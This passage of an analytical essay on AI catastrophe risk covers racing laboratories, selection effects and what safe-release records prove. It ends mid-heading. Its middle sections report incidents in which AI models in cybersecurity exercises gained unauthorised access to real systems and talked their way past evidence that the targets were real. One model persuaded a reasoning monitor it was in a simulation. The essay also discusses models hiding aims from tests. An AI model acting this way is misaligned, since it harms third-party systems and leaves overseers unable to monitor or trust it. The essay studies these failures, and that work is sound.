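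The letter is easier to explain if competition is driving the laboratories than if they think the work is safe. But the signatories ask only for the tools to slow down, and they disagree about using them. The Decoder quotes one from OpenAI who doesn't know what form the tools should take, and describes one from Google who thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. Signing also required little of the companies. Actually slowing down would be stronger evidence, and there is one small example of a laboratory stopping temporarily on its own after a scare. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

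The model's assumption that the project's value doesn't depend on who carries it out also fits AI badly. Elon Musk, who once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in 2025 that AI development was happening whether or not he took part, and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. A founder who reasons like this is comparing a world where his laboratory wins with one where somebody else's does. Five founders could each think that the technology is bad for the world but least bad in their own hands. At least four of them would be wrong about being the safest, even if all five had estimated the basic danger correctly.

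Joseph Rotblat's story combines the two explanations. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told his colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat understood the danger of the weapon from the start, but he later came to believe that he had overestimated the German threat.

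### Racing without underestimating anything

Economists have shown that firms can build a dangerous technology even if none of them misjudges the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, and safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. In an earlier version, described in the abstract of the talk *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026), completion times are random, and the probability of catastrophe depends on how the first firm to finish balanced speed against safety. Every firm suffers a large loss if a catastrophe happens, and otherwise the first firm takes a prize.

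Firms might race towards something they don't want. To use invented numbers, suppose five firms are competing for a prize worth 100. Whoever finishes first has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, which would cost every firm 300. Finishing first is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or −20, so each firm would prefer that nobody finished. But a firm expects to lose 90 if a rival finishes first, so it is 70 better off if it wins. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect this difference, because the firm suffers the same loss whoever causes it.

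If one firm cuts its safety work, raising its own risk to 32% and its chance of winning from 20% to 25%, its expected payoff improves from −76 to −74.5. If all five do the same, each again has a 20% chance of winning, and each firm's expected payoff falls to −82.4. All five end up worse off even though each knew the risks exactly.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derive several results from their fuller model:

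- Dividing the industry's resources among more firms shifts them from safety to speed. AGI arrives sooner, and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.
- Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.
- Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it makes catastrophe more or less likely depends on which side of the critical size the market is on.
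- Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public project can each improve matters in some circumstances.

The earlier version found that more rivals also weaken the incentive to race, because each firm has fewer resources and less influence over who wins. But a firm bears the consequences of its own carelessness only if it wins, and winning becomes less likely as rivals multiply. Overall, the firms always moved faster than would be best for society. When the competitors were countries, they also wanted to stop a rival from winning.

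In an article from their university (UChicago Harris, 2026), the economists say that this may explain why some AI leaders warn about the technology and ask for regulation while continuing to invest billions in it. Rules that bind everyone would relieve a firm of the pressure to cut safety work. The economists also suggest that if one firm could convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. The unilateralist's curse calls for a different remedy, because a laboratory that has overestimated the value of its project needs better information, whereas a laboratory in a race may need a way to bind itself and its rivals.

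In the model, racing can be rational for firms that value the prize and the catastrophe in a certain way. It is harder to establish whether real firms value them that way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the related claim that the race is a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is always an actor's best choice. It argues that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, those who race are misjudging the value of winning and the behaviour of rivals, rather than the danger.

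If the order in which laboratories build depends mainly on money and engineering talent, being first is little evidence that a laboratory's risk estimate is too low. The leading laboratory would probably be in the lead whether or not its estimate was too low, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the estimate needs little correction for selection. The danger itself may still be higher than it would have been without a race, because all the laboratories have spent less on safety.

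### Who joins and who leaves

Selection also works on individuals. If the people qualified to work at a laboratory have a normal spread of views about the danger, and the more worried half refuse to apply, the remaining candidates are on average 0.8 standard deviations more optimistic than the field. A survey of the laboratory's staff would show broad agreement that the risk was tolerable, partly because those who disagreed had never joined.

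*Making Sense of the Death Race* argues that people who start companies tend to overestimate their chances, and that those who run AI laboratories are the ones who managed to convince themselves that building superintelligence would be all right. According to the essay, some people in 2015 did think that controlling such a system would be as hard as launching a rocket, and "None of them founded OpenAI." The writers say they spoke to many of the founders beforehand, but they are committed opponents of the laboratories and offer recollections instead of data.

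Selection also works in the opposite direction, because people who think the danger is high may join a laboratory to reduce it. The Decoder notes that safety researchers are well represented among the letter's signatories. The essay describes other employees who expect the technology to kill everyone but reason that this will happen anyway and that the salary is good. It argues that cynics overemphasize this explanation, but says that some people at the laboratories do talk this way.

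No published survey seems to compare the risk estimates of people who joined a laboratory, people who turned down a job there and people who left. Without one, we can't say which type of selection is stronger. More than a thousand employees were worried enough to sign the open letter, but the signatures don't show how many of their colleagues read it and disagreed.

### When the highest estimate is the one people hear

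The statistical argument that suggests early developers are too optimistic can also be used to argue that the people who warn about them overestimate the risk. When someone ranks many uncertain estimates, the highest probably ranks first partly because it errs upward. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the blogger titotal (2026) applies this effect, known as the optimizer's curse, to threats of human extinction.

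The argument starts from the wide variation in risk estimates. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* reports that AI experts' answers about the chance of extinction in the next five years range from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. In the argument's model, a researcher examines 100 possible threats. Their true probabilities follow a power law with a minimum of 1 in 10 million, so a threat ten times as likely is roughly ten times as rare. Each of the researcher's estimates is too high or too low by a random factor, which is less than 100 about 68% of the time. The researcher then picks the threat with the highest estimate.

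Across several thousand runs, the median overestimate of the top threat was a factor of about 60,000. The researcher typically thought it had around a 1 in 100 chance of ending humanity, when the real figure was nearer 1 in a million.

titotal tested how the result depends on the assumptions. With 10 threats the overestimate was about 1,000-fold, and with 1,000 threats it was about a million-fold. Each reduction of the typical error by a factor of 10 cut the overestimate by a factor of about 100. Even if the researcher underestimated every threat by an average factor of 1,000, the top one still came out about ten times too high. Setting all the parameters against the effect at once could turn it into an underestimate, and setting them all in its favour gave a factor of a trillion.

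titotal also compared well-understood threats with speculative ones. Fifty threats had typical errors of a factor of 10, and fifty had typical errors of a factor of 100. In the median case the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one, but was really only a quarter as dangerous. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that AI poses about 100 times the existential risk of nuclear war. titotal points out that this gap is smaller than the one the model produces from errors alone.

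The replies focused on the model's assumptions. One commenter, dan.pandori, objected that the true risks in the model span only about two orders of magnitude while the errors span eight, which he thought fully explained the result. When titotal reran the model with a wider range of true risks and smaller errors, the median overestimate was still more than 100-fold. Jack_S objected that the model leaves out updating on evidence and assumes that almost none of the threats are really likely.

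The second part of this objection is easy to check. Under the default settings, the chance that any given threat exceeds 1% is 1 in 100,000, so the chance that at least one of the hundred does is about 1 in 1,000. Under these settings, a researcher who reports a 1% risk is almost certainly wrong even before the ranking starts. Someone who assumes serious threats are more common would make a much smaller correction. titotal acknowledges that the power law is the weakest part of the argument and that nobody can check it, since human extinction has never happened.

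Jack_S also doubted that concern about AI came from ranking a list. He argued that people with different intellectual backgrounds had identified the danger separately, often before anyone put numbers on it. titotal thinks much of the agreement arose because the people who study existential risk are closely connected and influenced each other. People with low estimates may also leave such groups out of annoyance, while those with high estimates recruit others. Sorting inside a laboratory might work in the opposite direction.

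Discussion may do little to resolve disagreements about the danger. Bostrom and colleagues warned that disagreement often survives full discussion, and it did in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament that titotal cites. Participants had incentives to persuade one another about existential risks, but few changed their minds.

titotal's model concerns one person ranking many threats, but the same reasoning applies to many people estimating one threat. Suppose the true risk from some AI system is 1 in 10,000, and five people estimate it with independent errors of the size titotal assumes. The highest estimate will typically be about 2%, and the lowest about 1 in 2 million. A newspaper that reports the most frightening number and a laboratory that goes ahead because its own number was the most reassuring would each be wrong by a factor of about 200, in opposite directions. The median of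 the five would be within a factor of about 12 of the truth two times out of three, provided that the five people had not all learned their errors from each other.

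## What a record without catastrophe shows

Estimates of AI risk vary so widely that a laboratory may prefer to point to its record. Suppose it has released twenty models, none of which has caused a catastrophe, and that any catastrophe would have left witnesses. Catastrophes that leave no survivors raise a separate problem.

### Twenty models

In the simplest case, each model has the same unknown chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. If that chance is 1%, the probability of twenty releases without a catastrophe is 0.99 to the twentieth power, or 82%. If it is 10%, the probability is 12%. The record therefore favours 1% over 10% by about 6.7 to 1, and someone who began with even odds between the two should now assign a probability of 13% to the 10% figure.

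A record of twenty safe releases hardly distinguishes a 1% risk of catastrophe per release from a 0.1% risk. The record has a probability of 82% if the risk is 1% and 98% if it is 0.1%, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.2. A short record without catastrophe is decent evidence against a very large risk, but almost no evidence that the risk is tiny.

If every value of the risk from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely before the first release (a "uniform prior"), then after *n* safe releases the chance that the next one causes a catastrophe is 1/(*n* + 2). After twenty safe releases, that is 1/22, or about 4.5%. The probability that the risk exceeds some value *x* is then (1 − *x*) to the power *n* + 1, so after twenty safe releases the laboratory can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 13%.

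The statistical "rule of three" gives an approximate 95% upper limit of 3/*n* on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure. The exact limit is the failure rate *p* at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, the solution is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The rule slightly overstates the limit for short records.

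| Safe models so far | Chance the next one fails (uniform prior) | Upper limit from the rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.03% | 0.1% |

Engineers faced this problem long before AI laboratories did. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of critical flight systems to be rarer than about one in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini found that someone who starts without strong opinions and watches a program run for some period without failing should give only about even odds that it will run for the same period again without failing. Supporting a claim about a billion hours would therefore take roughly a billion hours of testing, or 114,000 years. The same reasoning applies to a laboratory that has built twenty safe models.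 With a uniform prior over the chance that each model is safe, the probability that the next twenty-one are all safe is one half.

Counting smaller units, such as conversations instead of models, barely changes the estimated risk from the next model. If the twenty models had ten billion conversations between them, the rule of three puts the risk per conversation below 3 in 10 billion. But the next model will also have about half a billion conversations, and the same reasoning gives a 1 in 21 chance that one of them ends in catastrophe, which is almost the same as the estimate from counting models.

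The 4.5% figure also depends heavily on the uniform prior, which gave the very first model an even chance of causing a catastrophe. Few people believed that. Someone who started with an estimate of 1%, and held it as firmly as if they had already seen 98 safe models, would lower it only to 0.83% after seeing 20 more. Both estimates use the same record, so the roughly fivefold difference between them comes from the priors.

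### If danger begins at a threshold

These calculations treat the twenty-first model as another draw from the same batch as the first twenty. That may be wrong if danger begins at some level of capability, as in the earlier example of developers who each build one level higher than the last. If all twenty models were below the threshold, they were certain to be safe whether the threshold is just above them or far above them. The likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is therefore 1, and it would still be 1 after two hundred more models of the same strength.

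Most people would give some weight to each picture. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is an 80% chance that its next model belongs with the previous twenty, where the risk is 4.5%, and a 20% chance that it enters new territory, where the risk is 10%. The overall risk is then 0.8 × 4.5% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 5.6%. A thousand more safe models of the old kind would nearly eliminate the first term, but the total would stay above 2%. To get below that, the laboratory would need evidence that the next model is not in new territory, or that the new territory is safer than it assumed.

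However, the record is evidence about a threshold if dangerous capabilities produce warnings first. Capabilities may grow gradually, and a model just short of the threshold would probably do some visible harm. Suppose the chance of a visible warning is 60% if the threshold is close and 10% if it is far away. The absence of a warning then favours "far away" by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25 to 1. The worst candidate for a threshold is the ability to hide, because a model that can conceal its aims from its developers stops producing warnings when they matter most.

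### How one developer uses its record

The company Anthropic has set out this kind of argument in unusual detail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February considers whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, might sabotage an organisation that relies on it, for instance by distorting the results of safety research. One part of the case is called "Experience with prior models", and it runs roughly as follows:

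1. People have used the company's earlier models widely, including for high-stakes work.
2. If any of those models had been consistently pursuing harmful aims, somebody would probably have noticed warning signs.
3. Nobody has, so the company's way of training models tends to produce ones without such aims.
4. Opus 4.6 resembles its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in training and capability, so the conclusion probably applies to it too.

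The absence of warning signs is better evidence than the absence of catastrophe alone, because warning signs should be far more common than catastrophes. Anthropic says this argument cannot show in advance that all future models will be safe, because it requires a predecessor that had similar training, was not dramatically weaker, and gave no significant warnings while people were actively looking for them.

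The conclusion depends mostly on the second step. Suppose a model with harmful aims had a 90% chance of being detected, and a harmless one had a 10% chance of causing a false alarm. The absence of an alarm then favours "harmless" by 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1. If the harmful model had only a 20% chance of being detected, the ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, and years of uneventful use would be very weak evidence that the model is harmless.

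Anthropic combines the record with two other claims, that tests before release found no harmful aims and that the model is too poor at concealment to have fooled those tests. It regards none of the three as enough on its own. But the record and the tests could fail together. If each gave an independent ratio of 9, the two would give 81 to 1. If one in ten models with harmful aims could hide them from everybody, those models would pass the tests and behave well in use, and the combined ratio would drop to about 7. Anthropic acknowledges that a model might decide it must not get caught and do nothing noticeable for months. It considers this very unlikely at current levels of capability because less able models would first have tried something similar and failed, which again assumes gradual change.

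Two months later, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the argument from past models less weight because the new model was further ahead of Opus 4.6 than earlier releases had been of the models before them. Anthropic still thought the argument counted for something, and it rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August again uses experience with earlier models as a supporting claim. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi explains that the company's individual claims would have supported "very low", but it chose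 the higher rating because it had become less certain. The company is also finding it harder to tell how much successive models differ. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that its most concrete tests of what models can do no longer register improvements.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first assessment in the series, had rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". So over ten months the company's own estimate of the danger went up while the record without a catastrophe grew longer. The two are consistent because a few more releases add little to a record of this length, and each new model was less like the earlier models that made up the record.

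Outside reviewers also rely on uneventful records. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reviewed a different part of the February assessment, on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and development in a way that led to catastrophe. METR found the company's evidence inadequate and would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. But it accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field since its release. The lack of reports is reasonable evidence, since it would be hard to keep secret that a model on general sale could replace a whole field's researchers. But it is evidence only about that model and weaker ones, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that the review doesn't apply to Mythos Preview.

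### What smaller incidents add

By the summer of 2026 the record was no longer free of incidents. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched its own records for similar events, and it has since described four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each case a model was doing a cybersecurity exercise with its usual safeguards switched off. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected, and it attacked real targets while trying to complete the exercise.

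None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so the count of catastrophes would still be zero, but incidents like these should change the risk estimate. Suppose a catastrophe requires that a model does harm on real systems and that the harm then escalates, with a uniform prior for the chance of each step.

- After twenty models with no incidents at all, the estimated chance of an incident with the next model is 1/22. Nobody has seen whether incidents escalate, so that chance stays at 1/2. The risk of catastrophe is about 2.3%.
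- If four of the twenty models had incidents and none escalated, the chance of an incident is 5/22 and the chance of escalation is 1/6. The risk is about 3.8%.

The first figure is half of 4.5% because a catastrophe that needs two steps was less likely from the start. The incidents raise the estimate of how often models do harm and lower the estimate of how often that harm escalates. Here the first effect is larger, so the estimated risk of catastrophe rises, but with firmer beliefs about escalation it could rise or fall.

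Incidents also help distinguish between hypotheses much more than their absence does. Incidents in four models out of twenty would favour an incident rate of 20% over one of 1% by about 5,000 to 1, compared with the ratio of 6.7 from twenty models without a catastrophe.

Deciding which runs belong in the denominator is harder. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three of the incidents, involving six runs, or one harmful run in about 24,000. But when the company built a simulated exercise with the same kind of misconfiguration and no legitimate solution, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how well these simulations predict real-world behaviour, but the gap between 1 in 24,000 and 80% shows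 that an average over mostly easy cases is a poor guide to a hard one.

The most damaging detail for the argument from past models is that Anthropic did not find the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and happened in January 2026, until August. The company had evidently published its February assessment of that model without knowing about the incident. Its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious in any of the models involved. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation persuaded the monitor.

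Anthropic says the models never pursued anything beyond the exercise and did not try to conceal what they had done. If so, the January incident does not contradict the February claim, which was about consistent, hidden aims. But it weakens the assumption that somebody would have noticed a problem. If the chance of noticing falls from 90% to 50% in the earlier calculation, the evidential value of silence falls from 9:1 to 1.8:1. A model that actively hid its actions would be harder to notice than these were.

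How much weight to give the incidents also depends on why they happened. In July Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures, since the models appeared to think their targets were simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on, and that it should not have relied so heavily on their stated beliefs. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) reports that the company also backed away from a letter to Congress that had blamed the misconfiguration. A network mistake is easy to fix and would be weak evidence about later models, while a tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence could turn up in many other settings.

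Fixes made after an incident also affect the forecast. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes pausing the company's riskier training environments for several weeks and monitoring more of what its models do internally. An incident can therefore raise the estimate of how dangerous past models were, while the fixes lower the danger from the next model. A year with no incidents would have given nobody a reason to make those changes.

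### Centenarians and surviving firms

The argument so far assumes that no cases are missing from the record because of how they turned out. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) gives an example in which the strength of the evidence depends on how the cases were chosen. A researcher who wants to know whether a Mediterranean diet is good for the heart seeks out ten centenarians who eat one. None has had a fatal heart attack in a hundred years, but this tells him almost nothing about the diet, because he would have found ten such people even if it were rather unhealthy. If he had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random, and all ten had lived to a hundred, that would be very strong evidence for the diet.

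In an invented example, a person on the diet has a 5% chance of reaching a hundred if the diet protects the heart and a 1% chance if it doesn't. If ten people are picked young and all reach a hundred, that result is 5 to the tenth power, or nearly ten million, times as likely if the diet protects the heart. If the ten are picked because they are already a hundred, their ages are equally likely either way, so the ratio is 1.

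Judging the AI industry by today's leading laboratories leaves out any that closed after a ruinous accident. Suppose twenty laboratories start up, four have ruinous accidents and close, and sixteen carry on with clean records. With a uniform prior, someone who looks only at the sixteen survivors would estimate the risk for a new laboratory at 1/18, or about 6%. Someone who followed all twenty from the start would estimate it at 5/22, or about 23%.

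Survivorship bias is probably modest for catastrophes themselves, which people would remember even if the company no longer existed. It matters more for near misses and smaller failures, whose records can disappear when a firm closes, is bought or stops publishing. These events would provide the most evidence about the risk of something worse. To correct for the bias, researchers can do what David should have done and list every developer that trained a model above some size in a given year, then find out what happened to all of them.

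In Thomas's variation on Eddington's fishing-net example, someone who knows the pond designs the net to catch every fish in it, so the large holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish. Gaps in a laboratory's monitoring would be similarly reassuring if its engineers had left them only where they knew nothing could go wrong. The 2026 incidents suggest that gaps also exist where things can go wrong. Anthropic says it had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its bounds.

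### Incidents known only from disclosure

An outsider usually learns of an incident only if the developer notices it and chooses to publish it. If no serious incident has become public for any of the twenty models discussed earlier, that favors the hypothesis that 1% of models have a serious incident over the hypothesis that 10% do. The strength of that evidence depends on what share of serious incidents would become public.

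| Share of incidents that become public | How strongly silence favours 1% over 10% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6.7 to 1 |
| 50% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 20% | 1.4 to 1 |
| None | 1 to 1 |

A developer that notices half its incidents and publishes two-fifths of those is in the third row. It may be honest about everything it has noticed, but its public record still proves very little. In his review of the August assessment, thezvi asks whether Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved, given that it found the incidents only in a retrospective search after the events at OpenAI.

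Missing answers are easy to mistake for good news. When METR checked an internal survey that Anthropic had cited in February, it found that the company had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR had no such complaint about how the revised version presented evidence. A larger gap came to light in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the chats took place over eleven months and that Anthropic has since downgraded part of the safety verdict it gave itself in February. The filters can't be credited for the lack of known harm from those chats, since they were off, but the lack of harm doesn't show that the filters are unnecessary either, because few of the contractors were probably trying to build a weapon.

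Uneven disclosure distorts comparisons between companies the most. If two developers each have five incidents, and one publishes all five while the other publishes one, the more open developer will look five times as dangerous. A reader can correct for this only by estimating how much each company withholds. thezvi makes that kind of correction when he calls the August assessment a moderately positive update despite its bad news. He had expected mistakes at least as serious and had not expected the company to reveal them all. His judgment assumes that the company has not silently left out the worst ones.

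External review helps less if the developer controls what is published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's own assessment, and that Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they did not change their conclusions during its checks. In thezvi's summary, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. The fact that a critical review appeared is some evidence that Anthropic does not use its veto to suppress criticism. But if another developer had blocked a harsher review, the public would see no review, just as if nobody had asked for one.

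Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents with much wider access, for an initial eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents happened, and employees may share confidential information with it. This is closer to following a cohort from youth, because the investigators can look at cases the company did not select for them. Before the investigation was complete, Anthropic discovered the January incident while gathering transcripts for METR.

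## The anthropic shadow and whether survivors underestimate risk

No society can find an extinction-level accident in its own past, though its people may remember smaller ones, such as an accident that closed a laboratory. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) uses its title phrase for past catastrophes that nobody could have survived to record, and argues that their absence from the record makes survivors underestimate the risk of the worst events. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page, *anthropic shadow*, gives the same account.

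This argument is intuitive but probably wrong, though finding the mistake takes some care. It implies that the staff of a laboratory with a clean record should raise their risk estimate simply because they had to be alive to make it.

### One eruption in eleven

The argument starts from a simple model. Let P be the chance that a dangerous event, such as a supervolcanic eruption, happens in some long period, and let Q be the chance that humanity survives it. Suppose P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, and picture 1,000 planets going through one period. On 500 of them nothing happens. The other 500 have an eruption, and life survives on 50. That leaves 550 planets with anyone on them, and 50 of those, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The general formula for the frequency that survivors should expect to find is

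PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The true chance of an eruption was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high as 1 in 11. Ćirković (2007) had already published the same model and figure in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*. He attributed the gap to an asymmetry between past and future, since a vast catastrophe could happen tomorrow but nobody could find traces of one that happened yesterday.

The gap widens as the events become deadlier. It also widens as they become rarer, up to a limit of 1/Q. If Q is still 0.1 and P is 1 in 100, the true chance is 9.9 times what survivors should expect to see. If Q is zero, there is no limit, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone.

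The anthropic shadow is expected to affect hazards that meet three conditions. The hazard could have wiped out our species or its ancestors, its frequency is quite uncertain, and people estimate that frequency mainly from records on Earth. Asteroids, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and very strong solar flares all meet these conditions. The Moon keeps a better record of impacts than the Earth because it has far less erosion, but researchers can't yet date enough of its craters precisely.

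As a possible illustration, the 2010 paper plots the size of known craters on Earth against their age. The corner for large, recent craters is empty. In an online discussion, *[Link]: Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster*, a reader who replotted the data found even less sign of a shadow, with one impact in the supposedly empty corner. An empty corner would still be weak evidence, because large impacts are rare and a short recent period would probably contain none even if nobody's existence depended on their absence.

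### Two attempts to get around the shadow

Tegmark and Bostrom worried about a more extreme form of the same bias. They considered that something might sterilise a typical region of space every 10,000 years, and that we might live in a region that has been extraordinarily lucky. They thought the Earth's long survival could not rule this out, so they looked for evidence that did not depend on that survival.

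For most of the disasters they considered, the other planets provide such evidence. If Mars had collapsed into a black hole a billion years ago, we would probably still be here and could detect its gravity. The exception is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light, giving no warning and leaving no survivors. For this case they used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before it reached them. Because the Earth formed rather late, they could rule out an average interval between such events shorter than 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence and 1.1 billion years at 99.9%.

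In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used human survival as evidence and examined how badly the anthropic shadow could distort it. If the yearly rate of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of lasting *t* years is e to the power −μ*t*. Our species has lasted at least 200,000 years.

- At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long is about one in a million.
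- At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, it is about 1 in 10.
- Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000 gives the same 1 in 10.

The possible bias arises because a species must become able to study its own past before it can count the years it has survived. If that step takes a long time, every species that reaches it will find a long record of survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the step in four ways. When it happens by chance at a constant rate, the bias is small however low the rate is, and the strictest bound moves only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

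Suppose the step would normally take a million years, but species typically die out after a thousand. The few species that still reach it will do so after about a thousand years, so their records will be short. A species with a 200,000-year record therefore still has good evidence that the danger is low.

The bias becomes severe only if the step takes an almost fixed time. If it always takes 195,000 years, every species that looks back will find that it has survived at least that long, however high the risk was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a nearly fixed time implausible, because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The bounds are also consistent with the fossil record, in which human-like species typically lasted about 620,000 years.

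These bounds apply only to dangers that our ancestors also faced. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, his odds imply that the risk of extinction that year was more than four times the most cautious bound. The 200,000-year record is also not direct evidence about AI risk, because AI has existed for almost none of that time.

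### A coin, a dog and a Martian

Thomas thinks these precautions were unnecessary because survivors can estimate risk directly from their record. In a case he calls Supervolcano, Jack belongs to the *n*th generation on Earth. An eruption occurs before each generation with probability P, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack knows Q but not P, and he can count the eruptions so far. Thomas claims that if *n* is large, Jack should be confident that P is close to the frequency of eruptions he observes.

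The argument begins with an ordinary coin and changes one feature at a time:

1. Jacob tosses a coin of unknown bias many times. If 40% of the tosses land heads, he should become confident that the chance of heads is about 40%, and increasingly so as the tosses mount up.
2. Jacob's dog watches him. Each time the coin lands heads there is a known chance that she barks, but she never does. Her silence would suggest that there were few heads, except that Jacob has already counted them. If there were ten heads, the chance of silence is Q to the tenth power whatever the bias of the coin (Q being the chance that she stays quiet after a head). The silence therefore adds nothing.
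3. Jill lives on Mars, where nothing threatens life, and studies the geological record of the Earth. Eruptions take the place of heads, and fatal eruptions take the place of barks. Jill would be alive whatever had happened on Earth. She should estimate P just as Jacob estimated the bias.
4. Jack studies the same record from Earth, where a fatal eruption would have prevented his birth. But he and Jill can share everything they know about eruptions, and both know that Jack and Jill exist. All that remains is that he is Jack and she is Jill. Given what they share, each was equally likely to turn out to be either person whatever P is, so this fact has a likelihood ratio of 1. Jack should agree with Jill.

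Thomas argues that Jack and Jill both infer from the existence of an *n*th generation on Earth that no eruption had been fatal. Thomas therefore rejects the tempting reply that Jack, unlike Jill, could have known this without looking. Jack also had to learn that he himself belongs to this generation.

### Why the two effects cancel

The 5.5 figure correctly gives how often survivors should expect to find eruptions in their past if P is 1/2. But Jack already knows how often eruptions happened and wants to know P.

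Suppose Q is 0.1, as before, and Jack's planet has had exactly one eruption in eleven periods. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that P can only be 1/2 or 1/11, and that Jack initially considers them equally likely.

| Evidence | Favours | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Life survived all eleven periods | P = 1/11 | 281 to 1 |
| There was one eruption, given that life survived | P = 1/2 | 3.9 to 1 |
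| Both facts together | P = 1/11 | 72 to 1 |
| For comparison: one head in eleven tosses of a coin | P = 1/11 | 72 to 1 |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. Among planets where life survived, a single eruption is more typical of dangerous planets, because safe ones would usually have had none. But survival is also evidence that the planet is safe, and Jack has to take both facts into account. He then gets exactly the result an ordinary coin would have given him. As the record gets longer, both effects grow, and Jack becomes more confident that P is near the observed frequency.

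Of a million planets, half dangerous and half safe, about 700 dangerous planets and 195,500 safe ones still have life after eleven periods. About 270 of those dangerous planets and 19,300 of those safe ones have had exactly one eruption. So a typical survivor on a dangerous planet sees a misleadingly quiet past, but nearly 99% of the people who see exactly one past eruption live on safe planets.

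Thomas compares the mistake to neglecting a base rate, as when a doctor reads a test result without considering how common the disease is. He finds the same omission in the other two papers. The record looks uninformative in the fixed-time model of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues only because they assume that humans lasted long enough to study it. Counting that fact as evidence too restores the original bounds. Likewise, Tegmark and Bostrom could have worked directly from the fact that no vacuum decay has reached us in 13.7 billion years. They would then have obtained a minimum interval of about 4.5 billion years at 95% confidence, a stronger bound than the 2.5 billion years they got without using that fact.

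The 2010 paper also contains a second model, covering a series of possible disasters, that seems to support Thomas. The evidence in this model is that observers exist and that they have seen *k* disasters in *N* periods, and the priors for the disaster rate and for how deadly disasters are are both uniform. The estimate of the disaster rate is then exactly what it would be for a coin that landed heads *k* times in *N* tosses. Surviving the disasters is also evidence that they are not very deadly. After two survived disasters in four periods, the expected chance that a disaster is fatal falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

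### Where a critic can resist

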